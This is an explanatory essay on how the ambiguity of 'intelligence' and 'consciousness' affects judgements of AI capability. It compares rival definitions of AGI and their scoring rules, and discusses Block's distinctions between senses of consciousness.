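# How the ambiguity of "intelligence" and "consciousness" affects judgements of AI capability

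## What "intelligence", "consciousness" and "capability" can mean

"Intelligence" and "consciousness" are everyday words for features of human minds, and people now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do things that would take thought if a person did them. The abilities behind each word mostly occur together in people, but a machine can have one without the others. For example, a program may play superb chess and be unable to hold a conversation. Someone who calls that program intelligent may be right in one sense of the word and wrong in another, and a listener may assume the wrong sense. Some researchers think this ambiguity has distorted estimates of AI for decades, while others regard the words as ordinary shorthand that people handle well enough.

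The loose use of "intelligence" goes back to the field's name. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the proposal was meant to secure funding, used the name as a practical alternative to labels such as "automata studies", and did not define intelligence. Researchers then worked on particular abilities, such as reasoning or language, each with its own theory, and all of this work was called artificial intelligence.

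Much of the current argument concerns language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. That description makes it easy to underrate what they can do. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports that the psychologist Taylor Webb tried the language model GPT-3 in early 2022 and was shocked that it solved many abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are exams written for people.

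Calling a system "capable" claims less than calling it "intelligent". "Capability" means what a system can do under stated test conditions, whatever its inner workings. But as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort the test allows.

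Roughly, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. But definitions of AGI differ a good deal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that requires a "strong AI" to be conscious, which makes the meaning of one ambiguous term depend on another. People who argue about whether AGI has arrived often use different definitions without saying so, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to this.

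### Suitcase words

In the interview *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist who cofounded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called words like "consciousness" suitcase words. He argued that people pack into them a jumble of things they can't yet explain, and then treat the jumble as a single thing with no parts to study.

"Consciousness" was Minsky's main example of a suitcase word, a single word for many different things. He thought it covered "perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms" in the brain, all interacting. On his account, asking whether you were conscious of having just smiled is nearly the same as asking whether you remember smiling, and a "yes" means that you have access to some record of the smile. You usually can't say how you produced the smile, because no record of that is available to you. "Memory" is also a suitcase word, covering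 perhaps dozens of different phenomena.

The figure of 40 or 50 is a guess, and Minsky gave no list. Minsky also made a stronger claim, which many philosophers reject, that once science has explained the mechanisms there will be no further mystery about subjective experience. But the weaker claim, that there are many mechanisms, is enough to complicate judgements of machines, because a machine might have some of them and lack the rest. Minsky's example was that some computer programs of the 1990s already kept better records of their own activity than people do, though they were not nearly as smart.

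The label "suitcase word" applies easily. Minsky also used it for "philosopher", which covers both people who make new theories and people who teach the history of old ones, yet hardly anyone has trouble with that ambiguity. A word can cover many things without causing harm as long as nobody infers one of them from another.

### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, describes how that inference goes wrong. He separates performance, which is success at a specific task, from competence, which is the broader ability that a person who succeeded at that task would normally have.

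Brooks gave everyday examples in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible reply, and assumes the stranger also knows how to pay on the bus. This is a reasonable assumption because people who know one usually know the other. Similarly, a person who described a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park could also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. The labelling systems of 2017 could produce that description but couldn't answer questions.

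The example is out of date, since present-day models easily answer questions about Frisbees. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks takes credit for predicting that something big and new would follow deep learning, but admits he had no idea it would be language models. Brooks thinks his complaint about the inference still applies. Futurism quotes him as telling IEEE Spectrum that the models people use to infer competence from performance "don't apply to AI systems". The 2026 scorecard makes a similar point about humanoid robots, which can dance and somersault on hard floors after long practice, but cannot find their way around an unfamiliar, cluttered house as a four-year-old can.

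*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams can test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can catch the mistake with a question or two. The paper defines a "keystone" as a smallest possible set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. The same questions work for models if models interpret the concept in the same ways as people. But a model with a misunderstanding that no human has can answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong.

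To see whether this happens, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. These are old models, and their failure rates are little guide to those of models in late 2026. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the framework assumes by definition that a person who passes the keystone can use the concept. Most teachers have met students who can recite a definition but can't recognise an example.

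There is better evidence that people carry their habits of inference over to machines. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed survey respondents how an unnamed model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get a different one right. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change what respondents believed about the second, so people don't assume that success on one question predicts success on every other. But in settings where mistakes have serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models of the time.

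The same study describes a hypothetical model that gets arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, a pattern no ordinary student shows. A user who concludes that the model can do all mathematics may end up with more errors than one who uses a weaker model only for arithmetic.

Other studies had similar results. In earlier experiments summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people were good at predicting a person's performance on one task from that person's performance on another, but bad at doing this for a language model. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

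### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness

"Intelligence is a fuzzy word" can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

A word is ambiguous if it has several senses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, "child" can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring, so a woman with a forty-year-old son has a child in the first sense but not the second. "Intelligence" seems to be ambiguous too. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which is thinking the way humans do, from human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as they do. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity just by stating which sense they meant.

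Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. Even if everyone agrees that "child" means a young person, childhood doesn't end on a particular day. A speaker can't fix this by explaining what they meant. They can only choose a cutoff, such as the eighteenth birthday, and acknowledge that they chose it. The phrase "about as broad as a human's", in the gloss on AGI above, is vague in this way.

Contestedness is a dispute over what ought to count as an instance of a concept. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie compared two remarks about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art probably don't agree on the proper use of "work of art". Gallie also imagined a championship with no points or referees, in which each team's supporters call their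 own side the champions because they think it plays best. They all use "champions" to praise an achievement with several parts, but they weigh the parts differently, with some valuing speed and others spin.

"Intelligence" fits much of that description. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a new model. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed mainly about whether it counted as general intelligence. More test results alone won't settle that kind of disagreement. Gallie added that the rival parties should all look back to a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "intelligence" meets this condition. The human mind seems the obvious candidate, though people admire different things about it.

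Ambiguity is also easy to confuse with generality, which is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains that "uncle" has only one meaning, though it covers both a mother's brothers and a father's brothers. A defender of the word "intelligence" can argue that it also has one meaning that covers many kinds. General words are useful because they let people apply what they learn about one case to others. A girl who learns that her cat has a third eyelid rightly expects the neighbour's cat to have one. If "intelligent" is like "cat", then inferring one ability from another is good practice. Whether "intelligent" is like "cat" depends on how abilities occur together in machines, which we can't learn from a dictionary.

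### The slide between senses

Ambiguity does most of its damage inside arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a compact specimen, which trades on the two senses of "child": children ought not to work, and everybody is somebody's child, so nobody ought to work. The corresponding argument about a chess program goes like this:

1. The program beats the world chess champion.
2. People who can do that are intelligent.
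3. So the program is intelligent.
4. Whatever is intelligent can explain its moves and cope with a change in the rules.
5. So the program can do these things.

The computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without having the abilities in line 5. According to Brooks, chess programs of this type search a huge tree of possible moves and score the positions. They can give no reason for a move except that it leads to a part of the tree where the opponent has worse options, and they can teach a human only by serving as a practice opponent. Brooks adds in MIT Technology Review that a small change in the rules would have disrupted Deep Blue's play, though it doesn't disrupt a human's.

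The meaning of "intelligent" changes at line 3. In line 2 the word describes people and includes everything that usually accompanies strong chess in a person. The match supports line 3 only if "intelligent" there means "very good at chess". Line 4 uses the wide meaning again. With the narrow meaning throughout, line 3 is true and line 4 is false. With the wide meaning throughout, line 4 is plausible, but nothing supports line 3, since line 2 is only about people.

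Brooks thinks this kind of slide lies behind fears of runaway AI, which is AI that contributes to AI research and so improves its own abilities faster than people can follow or control. In his view, suitcase words lead people to treat different capabilities as interchangeable. He compares these people to someone who sees a more efficient petrol engine and concludes that warp drive is coming soon.

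Ambiguous words may not be the only cause of these misjudgements. Someone who reasons "It plays like a grandmaster, so it could teach me chess" makes the same mistake without using "intelligent" or any similarly ambiguous word. They are generalizing badly from people to machines, by assuming that abilities found together in people also occur together in machines. If most people go wrong in that way, clearer vocabulary won't help them much.

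A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Anyone who expected in 2017 that software able to label a Frisbee photo would soon answer questions about Frisbees was reasoning badly, but such software did arrive within a few years. Showing that an argument shifts between meanings of a word removes one reason to expect an ability, but doesn't show that the ability isn't coming. It may also be possible to make the case for runaway AI without using the word "intelligence".

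Three questions follow. Do "intelligence" and "consciousness" hide real differences between abilities, or are they merely general terms, like "uncle"? Is a system's success at one task after another evidence of generality? Do metaphors change what people believe about runaway AI, or do people mostly choose metaphors that suit what they already think?

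## Rival definitions of machine intelligence and the verdicts they give

Defining "intelligence" is an obvious remedy for its ambiguity, but there are many definitions to choose from. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about twenty years ago that had already found more than seventy. Five that matter in current arguments about AI use different measures, so a system can score well on one and badly on another: reward earned across all possible environments, efficiency in learning, a profile of ten human abilities, rank against skilled adults, and success at paid work.

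### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent, whether human, animal or machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they propose that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
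- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
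- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter's sum covers infinitely many environments, so it can't weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

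On this definition Deep Blue has very little intelligence. Chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Under their definition, beating the world chess champion therefore doesn't show that a program is intelligent.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor to motivate the definition. The most damaging objection concerns the reference machine.

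The choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's score. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a suitable program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are exponential in K, so a change of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly this can affect scores. For example, an environment might give full reward forever to an agent that first goes left and none to an agent that first goes right. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

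With constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run comes as close as you like to the top score on some machine. That includes an agent that does nothing. They also proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent that comes first when it uses the same machine as the test, can come almost last on another. (Hutter is thus a co-author of both the definition and the objection.)

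Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural. A ranking based on an everyday programming language might look sensible, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One could require the machine to be simple to describe on a second machine, but then one has to choose the second machine. So the formula gives a definite ranking only after somebody chooses a machine, and it doesn't determine which one to choose.

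### Learning a skill and having one

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) criticises tests of skill because developers who know the task in advance can achieve a high score by building in knowledge about it or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same ten hours of practice at an unfamiliar game, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent.

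Chollet also adjusts for how much the test differs from the practice. He starts with the shortest program that would do perfectly in practice and considers how much new code it would take to turn it into one that copes with the test. The task's "generalization difficulty" is that amount divided by the length of the shortest program that copes with the test. It is zero if the simplest way to succeed in practice also works in the test.

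Ranking individuals by how efficiently they learn can give the opposite order from ranking them by the skills they have accumulated. *Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but can't do much yet, so the answer depends on which of the two we measure.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to take human tasks as its reference. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route.

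Chollet's definition requires somebody to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth. Chollet admits that these values are subjective, which is the definition's main weakness as a neutral measure. Its measure of difficulty uses the same kind of program length as Legg and Hutter's K, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. In practice, researchers use Chollet's ARC puzzles, which assume as little acquired knowledge as possible, but an ARC score still measures skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

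*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. For example, an elderly judge may learn new software slowly but still decide hard cases better than any of their colleagues.

### Comparisons with people and their work

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It uses adapted human tests to score ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists built on a century of human test results. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

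| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so their total scores are less interesting than how the scores vary across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide such gaps. A model that can hold a whole codebase in its working memory may seem to remember a project, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when the work takes weeks.

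In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must reach a level's standard on most tasks, and by this definition the systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

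The performance scale has several steps, but generality has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees of generality. The objection matters because, if "most" means more than half, a system that reaches the median on 55% of tasks and fails at the rest is a Competent AGI, while one that reaches the 99th percentile on 45% and fails at the rest is not.

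Judging a machine by its performance also requires a list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as the basis for that list. It argues that existing benchmarks omit parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender add that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI more exactly, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

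Profit is easy to measure but a poor sign of general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The charter's wording is better in this respect because it concerns the work itself. But Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that nobody could assess it without testing the system on an ever-growing set of tasks. The set also changes with technology. In 1800 most work was farm work, so a fleet of self-driving tractors might have come close to meeting the definition.

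### How to combine uneven scores

Whichever abilities a definition includes, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose system A scores 95, 95, 95, 95 and 10 on five abilities, and system B scores 70 on all five.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 78 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | about 61 | 70 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 | B |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five, so A's four strengths make up for its weakness. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root, which gives a very low score much more influence. The minimum is simply the lowest score. People can choose different rules and still agree about what A and B can do.

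Small changes to the scores or weights can also change the ranking. If A's worst score rose from 10 to 21, A would rank first by the geometric mean, but B would still rank first by the minimum. If the fifth ability counted for 30% of the total instead of 20%, B would rank first even by the arithmetic mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of a system's scores, weighted equally. They concede that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which seems to call for a rule other than averaging.

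Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this the main objection to their score. Fourati calculates a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to ones that weight low scores heavily, and then averages the results. GPT-5's score falls to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) goes further. It uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities, and the system has to pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level.

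Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean can hide a serious gap, but the stricter numbers also have problems. The geometric mean of any profile with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but the result depends on the tiny number chosen. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning benchmarks. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

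The best rule depends on what the score is for. B is better for a task that needs all five abilities at once, while A is better if the task needs only the first four or another program can supply the fifth. For some dangers, the most relevant number may be the highest score, which neither kind of average shows. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic could arrive before AGI, so a low score for generality would not rule out that danger.

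### Why the verdicts differ

To test how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones assessed the strong claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the DeepMind levels, the ten-ability profile or Chollet's learning efficiency, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. This disagreement is unsurprising because the definitions measure such different quantities. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, however, so another assessor might place some definitions differently, and newer systems might change the results.

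One explanation is that "intelligence" is what Gallie called an essentially contested concept, so rival parties disagree about which achievements deserve the word. As further signs of this, Aguilera Briones notes that people revise their use of the word when new cases appear, and that the parties know others use it differently.

Some of the disagreement may be shallower than that. Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes a helpful precedent. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that scholars kept attacking one another's definitions of probability, and concluded that they were defining two separate things. One was how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the other was how often something happens in the long run.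 Each needed its own definition. In the same way, "learns efficiently" and "can already do many things" could be two concepts that happen to share a word. (Chen still hopes for a single definition, and proposes the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.)

People also want these labels for reasons other than measurement. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that "AI" is a thick normative concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling a product AI can lend it prestige and suggest that it has agency or authority. Hanna and Bender likewise think that companies use "AGI" to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketing weakened its effect through overuse, and that they choose definitions to suit their finances.

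This helps to explain why parties who could easily adopt separate terms keep arguing over a single one. Their definitions can still be meaningful, since a company with a financial motive may propose a test that its product could fail.

Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that policy intended to govern "AI" must fail if the term doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. That seems too strong, because "vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and traffic law still works by specifying which rules apply to each.

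### Proposals to replace or discipline the word

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose asking how generally models perform instead of whether they are intelligent. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that we want systems that can do many things, that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and that a single real property called intelligence produces the success. They keep only the first. As evidence, they show that models with higher ARC scores aren't reliably the ones people prefer to talk to, or the ones that do best at everyday tasks such as answering questions and coding.

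That is a fair warning against reading too much into one puzzle test, though people may also prefer a model for its tone. The replacement has difficulties too, because averaging performance over "tasks" requires someone to say which tasks and how often each occurs. Legg and Hutter tried to solve this problem with their weights. Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average isn't enough, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another on trivial ones. They therefore measure generality by how narrowly a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. Taken alone, this measure oddly counts a model that can solve only the very easiest tasks as extremely general, because its spread is tiny.

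Goldfeder and colleagues want to give up generality as well. They argue that humans only seem general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers beat him easily. In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. Progress would mean learning new tasks faster, and they expect specialised systems to do best.

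Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that denying that human intelligence is general confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true because they use "general" in different senses.

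The new term isn't obviously clearer than the old one. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, but "anything important" is hardly easier to assess than "economically valuable work". Their table of failed definitions also lists OpenAI's wording twice, once wrongly attributed to Morris and colleagues. They reject it as inconsistent in one row and as impossible to assess in the other, though they do say that a definition can fail for several reasons.

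Others would keep the term "AGI" only for some purposes. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* asks researchers to drop it as their overall aim. Aguilera Briones proposes agreeing on a definition before judging whether a system meets it, and recording who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it. The reported $100 billion test shows why the record might be useful. When a contract depends on whether AGI exists, the parties have a direct interest in what the word means. An agreed definition can stop people from changing the test after seeing the result, though it can't make them value the same abilities.

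### The case for a vague destination

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the loose term "AGI" by comparing it to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. Someone who sets out from New York for "the Bay Area" can choose the right roads for days. Whether they meant San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose matters only near the end.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a word without sharp boundaries is useless. Deep Blue, for example, isn't AGI under any of the five definitions. It does badly in most environments, doesn't learn new skills, lacks nearly all of the ten abilities, is narrow on the DeepMind scale and can't do most jobs. People in 1997 could say that AGI was a long way off without choosing a definition, and most of the five didn't exist yet. The comparison also fits later events, as better systems led to more disputes about the word, including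 those over the AGI announcements of September 2026.

However, the Bay Area's cities are close together, so the comparison works only if a system that satisfies one definition of AGI will soon satisfy the others. There is some evidence against this. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, but the date for full automation of labour at 2116. These forecasts may be badly out of date, but they are 69 years apart for two descriptions that sound nearly the same. Perhaps the experts thought that machines would be able to do the work long before anyone let them, or perhaps the wording swayed them. In either case, "human-level AI" was not a clearly defined goal, even when it still seemed far off.

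Irving's comparison also does not weaken the complaint about prestige, because a vague word can guide researchers and still help a company sell something less capable than buyers imagine.

How much the vagueness matters depends on how the word is used. It may do little harm in a conversation about where the field is heading, but it is a serious defect in a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives. In those cases, Aguilera Briones's advice to settle the definition first seems right. As Aguilera Briones also says, much safety research doesn't need an agreed definition, because researchers can study how a system behaves and what risks it poses without deciding whether to call it AGI.

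## Senses of consciousness and what each says about ability

The rival definitions of intelligence all describe something a system can do. Some senses of "consciousness" do too, but the most debated one concerns whether a system has experiences, and nobody knows how that affects performance. So someone who calls an AI conscious may or may not be making a claim about its abilities.

### Block's four senses

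The philosopher Ned Block (1994), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, describes consciousness as a "mongrel concept", a mixture that people treat as a single thing. Where Minsky guessed at dozens of mechanisms, Block makes do with four senses:

- **Phenomenal consciousness** is experience. There is something it is like to taste wine or to have a toothache.
- **Access consciousness** is the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.
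- **Monitoring consciousness** is keeping track of one's own states, either by some kind of internal scanning or by having thoughts about them, such as the thought that one is in pain.
- **Self-consciousness** is having a concept of oneself and using it in thought. Chimpanzees that see a painted spot on their own face in a mirror usually try to wipe it off, which may be a sign of it. Monkeys don't.

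Block gives an example of experience without access: you are absorbed in a conversation and notice only at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's account, you were experiencing the noise all along, but you couldn't think about it or decide to close the window until noon. Someone who distrusts introspection might reply that there was no experience until noon, and it is hard to see how to settle the matter.

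*Availability* (Chalmers, 1997), a commentary on the paper, calls the distinction very useful and agrees that one can imagine either kind of consciousness without the other. But imagining them apart shows only that there are two concepts. *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block, 1996) points out that "water" and "H2O" are different concepts of the same thing, and that experience and access may likewise turn out to be the same thing in the brain.

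### The fallacy

Block's main target is an argument based on blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often have a blind area in their field of view. If an experimenter shows them an X or an O there, they report seeing nothing, yet some can reliably guess which it was. They don't use this information unprompted. In a well-known example, which Block thinks is somewhat embellished, a thirsty patient fails to reach for a glass of water in the blind area.

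Several writers concluded from blindsight that consciousness must enable the brain to use information in reasoning and action. But the patient lacks both the experience of seeing the X and access to the information that it is there. The lack of access is enough to explain the failure, since access just is availability for use. The argument therefore attributes to experience a function that clearly belongs to access. Experience may help to produce access, but blindsight doesn't show that it does.

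Block also imagines a patient with "super-blindsight", who learns to guess without prompting. This patient comes to know that there is an X without any visual experience of it, and can then reason about it. No such patient seems to exist. This may suggest that experience and access go together in human brains, but it is weak evidence about machines.

John Searle, another philosopher, made a similar argument in 1992 about people who have a mild epileptic seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carry on mechanically. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and inferred that consciousness adds flexibility and creativity. Block replies that nobody had shown that experience was missing. A patient who threads his way through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids, but his thinking is clearly impaired. Searle had also written that a driver who was totally unconscious of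 the road would crash, although the epileptic driver got home. Block thinks Searle used "unconscious" to mean a lack of experience in one place and a lack of access in the other.

People can also easily confuse these senses of consciousness when judging AI. Someone who sees a model use information flexibly may conclude that it has experiences, while someone who is sure it has no experiences may conclude that it can't really reason or plan.

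### Which senses are abilities

| Sense | Is it an ability? | Can behaviour test for it? | What it implies about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal | Not by definition | Not reliably, least of all in a system trained on human behaviour | Unknown |
| Access | Yes | Mostly | The system can put the information to use, perhaps badly |
| Monitoring | Yes | Partly, if one can check reports against internal states | It may catch some of its own errors |
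| Self-consciousness | Yes | Partly | It can take facts about itself into account |

Even the senses of "consciousness" that refer to abilities don't require much intelligence. Block thinks that animals far simpler than humans have access consciousness. A 1990s laptop could scan some of its own states, so it had a minimal form of monitoring consciousness, but nobody thought it was conscious in the ordinary sense.

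Phenomenal consciousness could still accompany high performance without being an ability. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) are unconvinced by the argument that developers will create consciousness as they build more capable AI because consciousness goes with greater capability in animals. Evolution had limited energy and data, and had to build on the brains of earlier animals. Engineers work under different limits and may reach the same performance by another route. However, some AI researchers deliberately borrow from theories of consciousness to make their systems more capable. If that works, consciousness and high performance could occur together in machines as a result of design.

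### Whether experience depends on life

Computational functionalism is the view that a system is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation, whether in neurons or silicon chips. Butlin and colleagues mention an influential argument for the view by David Chalmers. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that did exactly the same job, the person's behaviour would stay the same throughout. If the person's experience changed radically along the way, they would act as though they hadn't noticed, which is hard to believe.

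The argument works only if such parts are possible. If what a neuron does depends on its being a living cell, perhaps no lifeless part could do exactly the same job.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a rival view, biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In a 2025 paper, he argues that people expect smarter machines to become conscious partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026) notes that biological naturalism would rule out consciousness in current AI systems. Seth is more open to consciousness in machines that are much more like living things.

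Functionalists needn't think that intelligence brings experience with it. As Butlin and colleagues explain, two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs by different algorithms, and a functionalist can hold that only one of them is conscious. Seth also sets no limit on how intelligent an unconscious machine could become. This dispute therefore matters a great deal for whether AI systems can suffer but has hardly any bearing on what they will be able to do.

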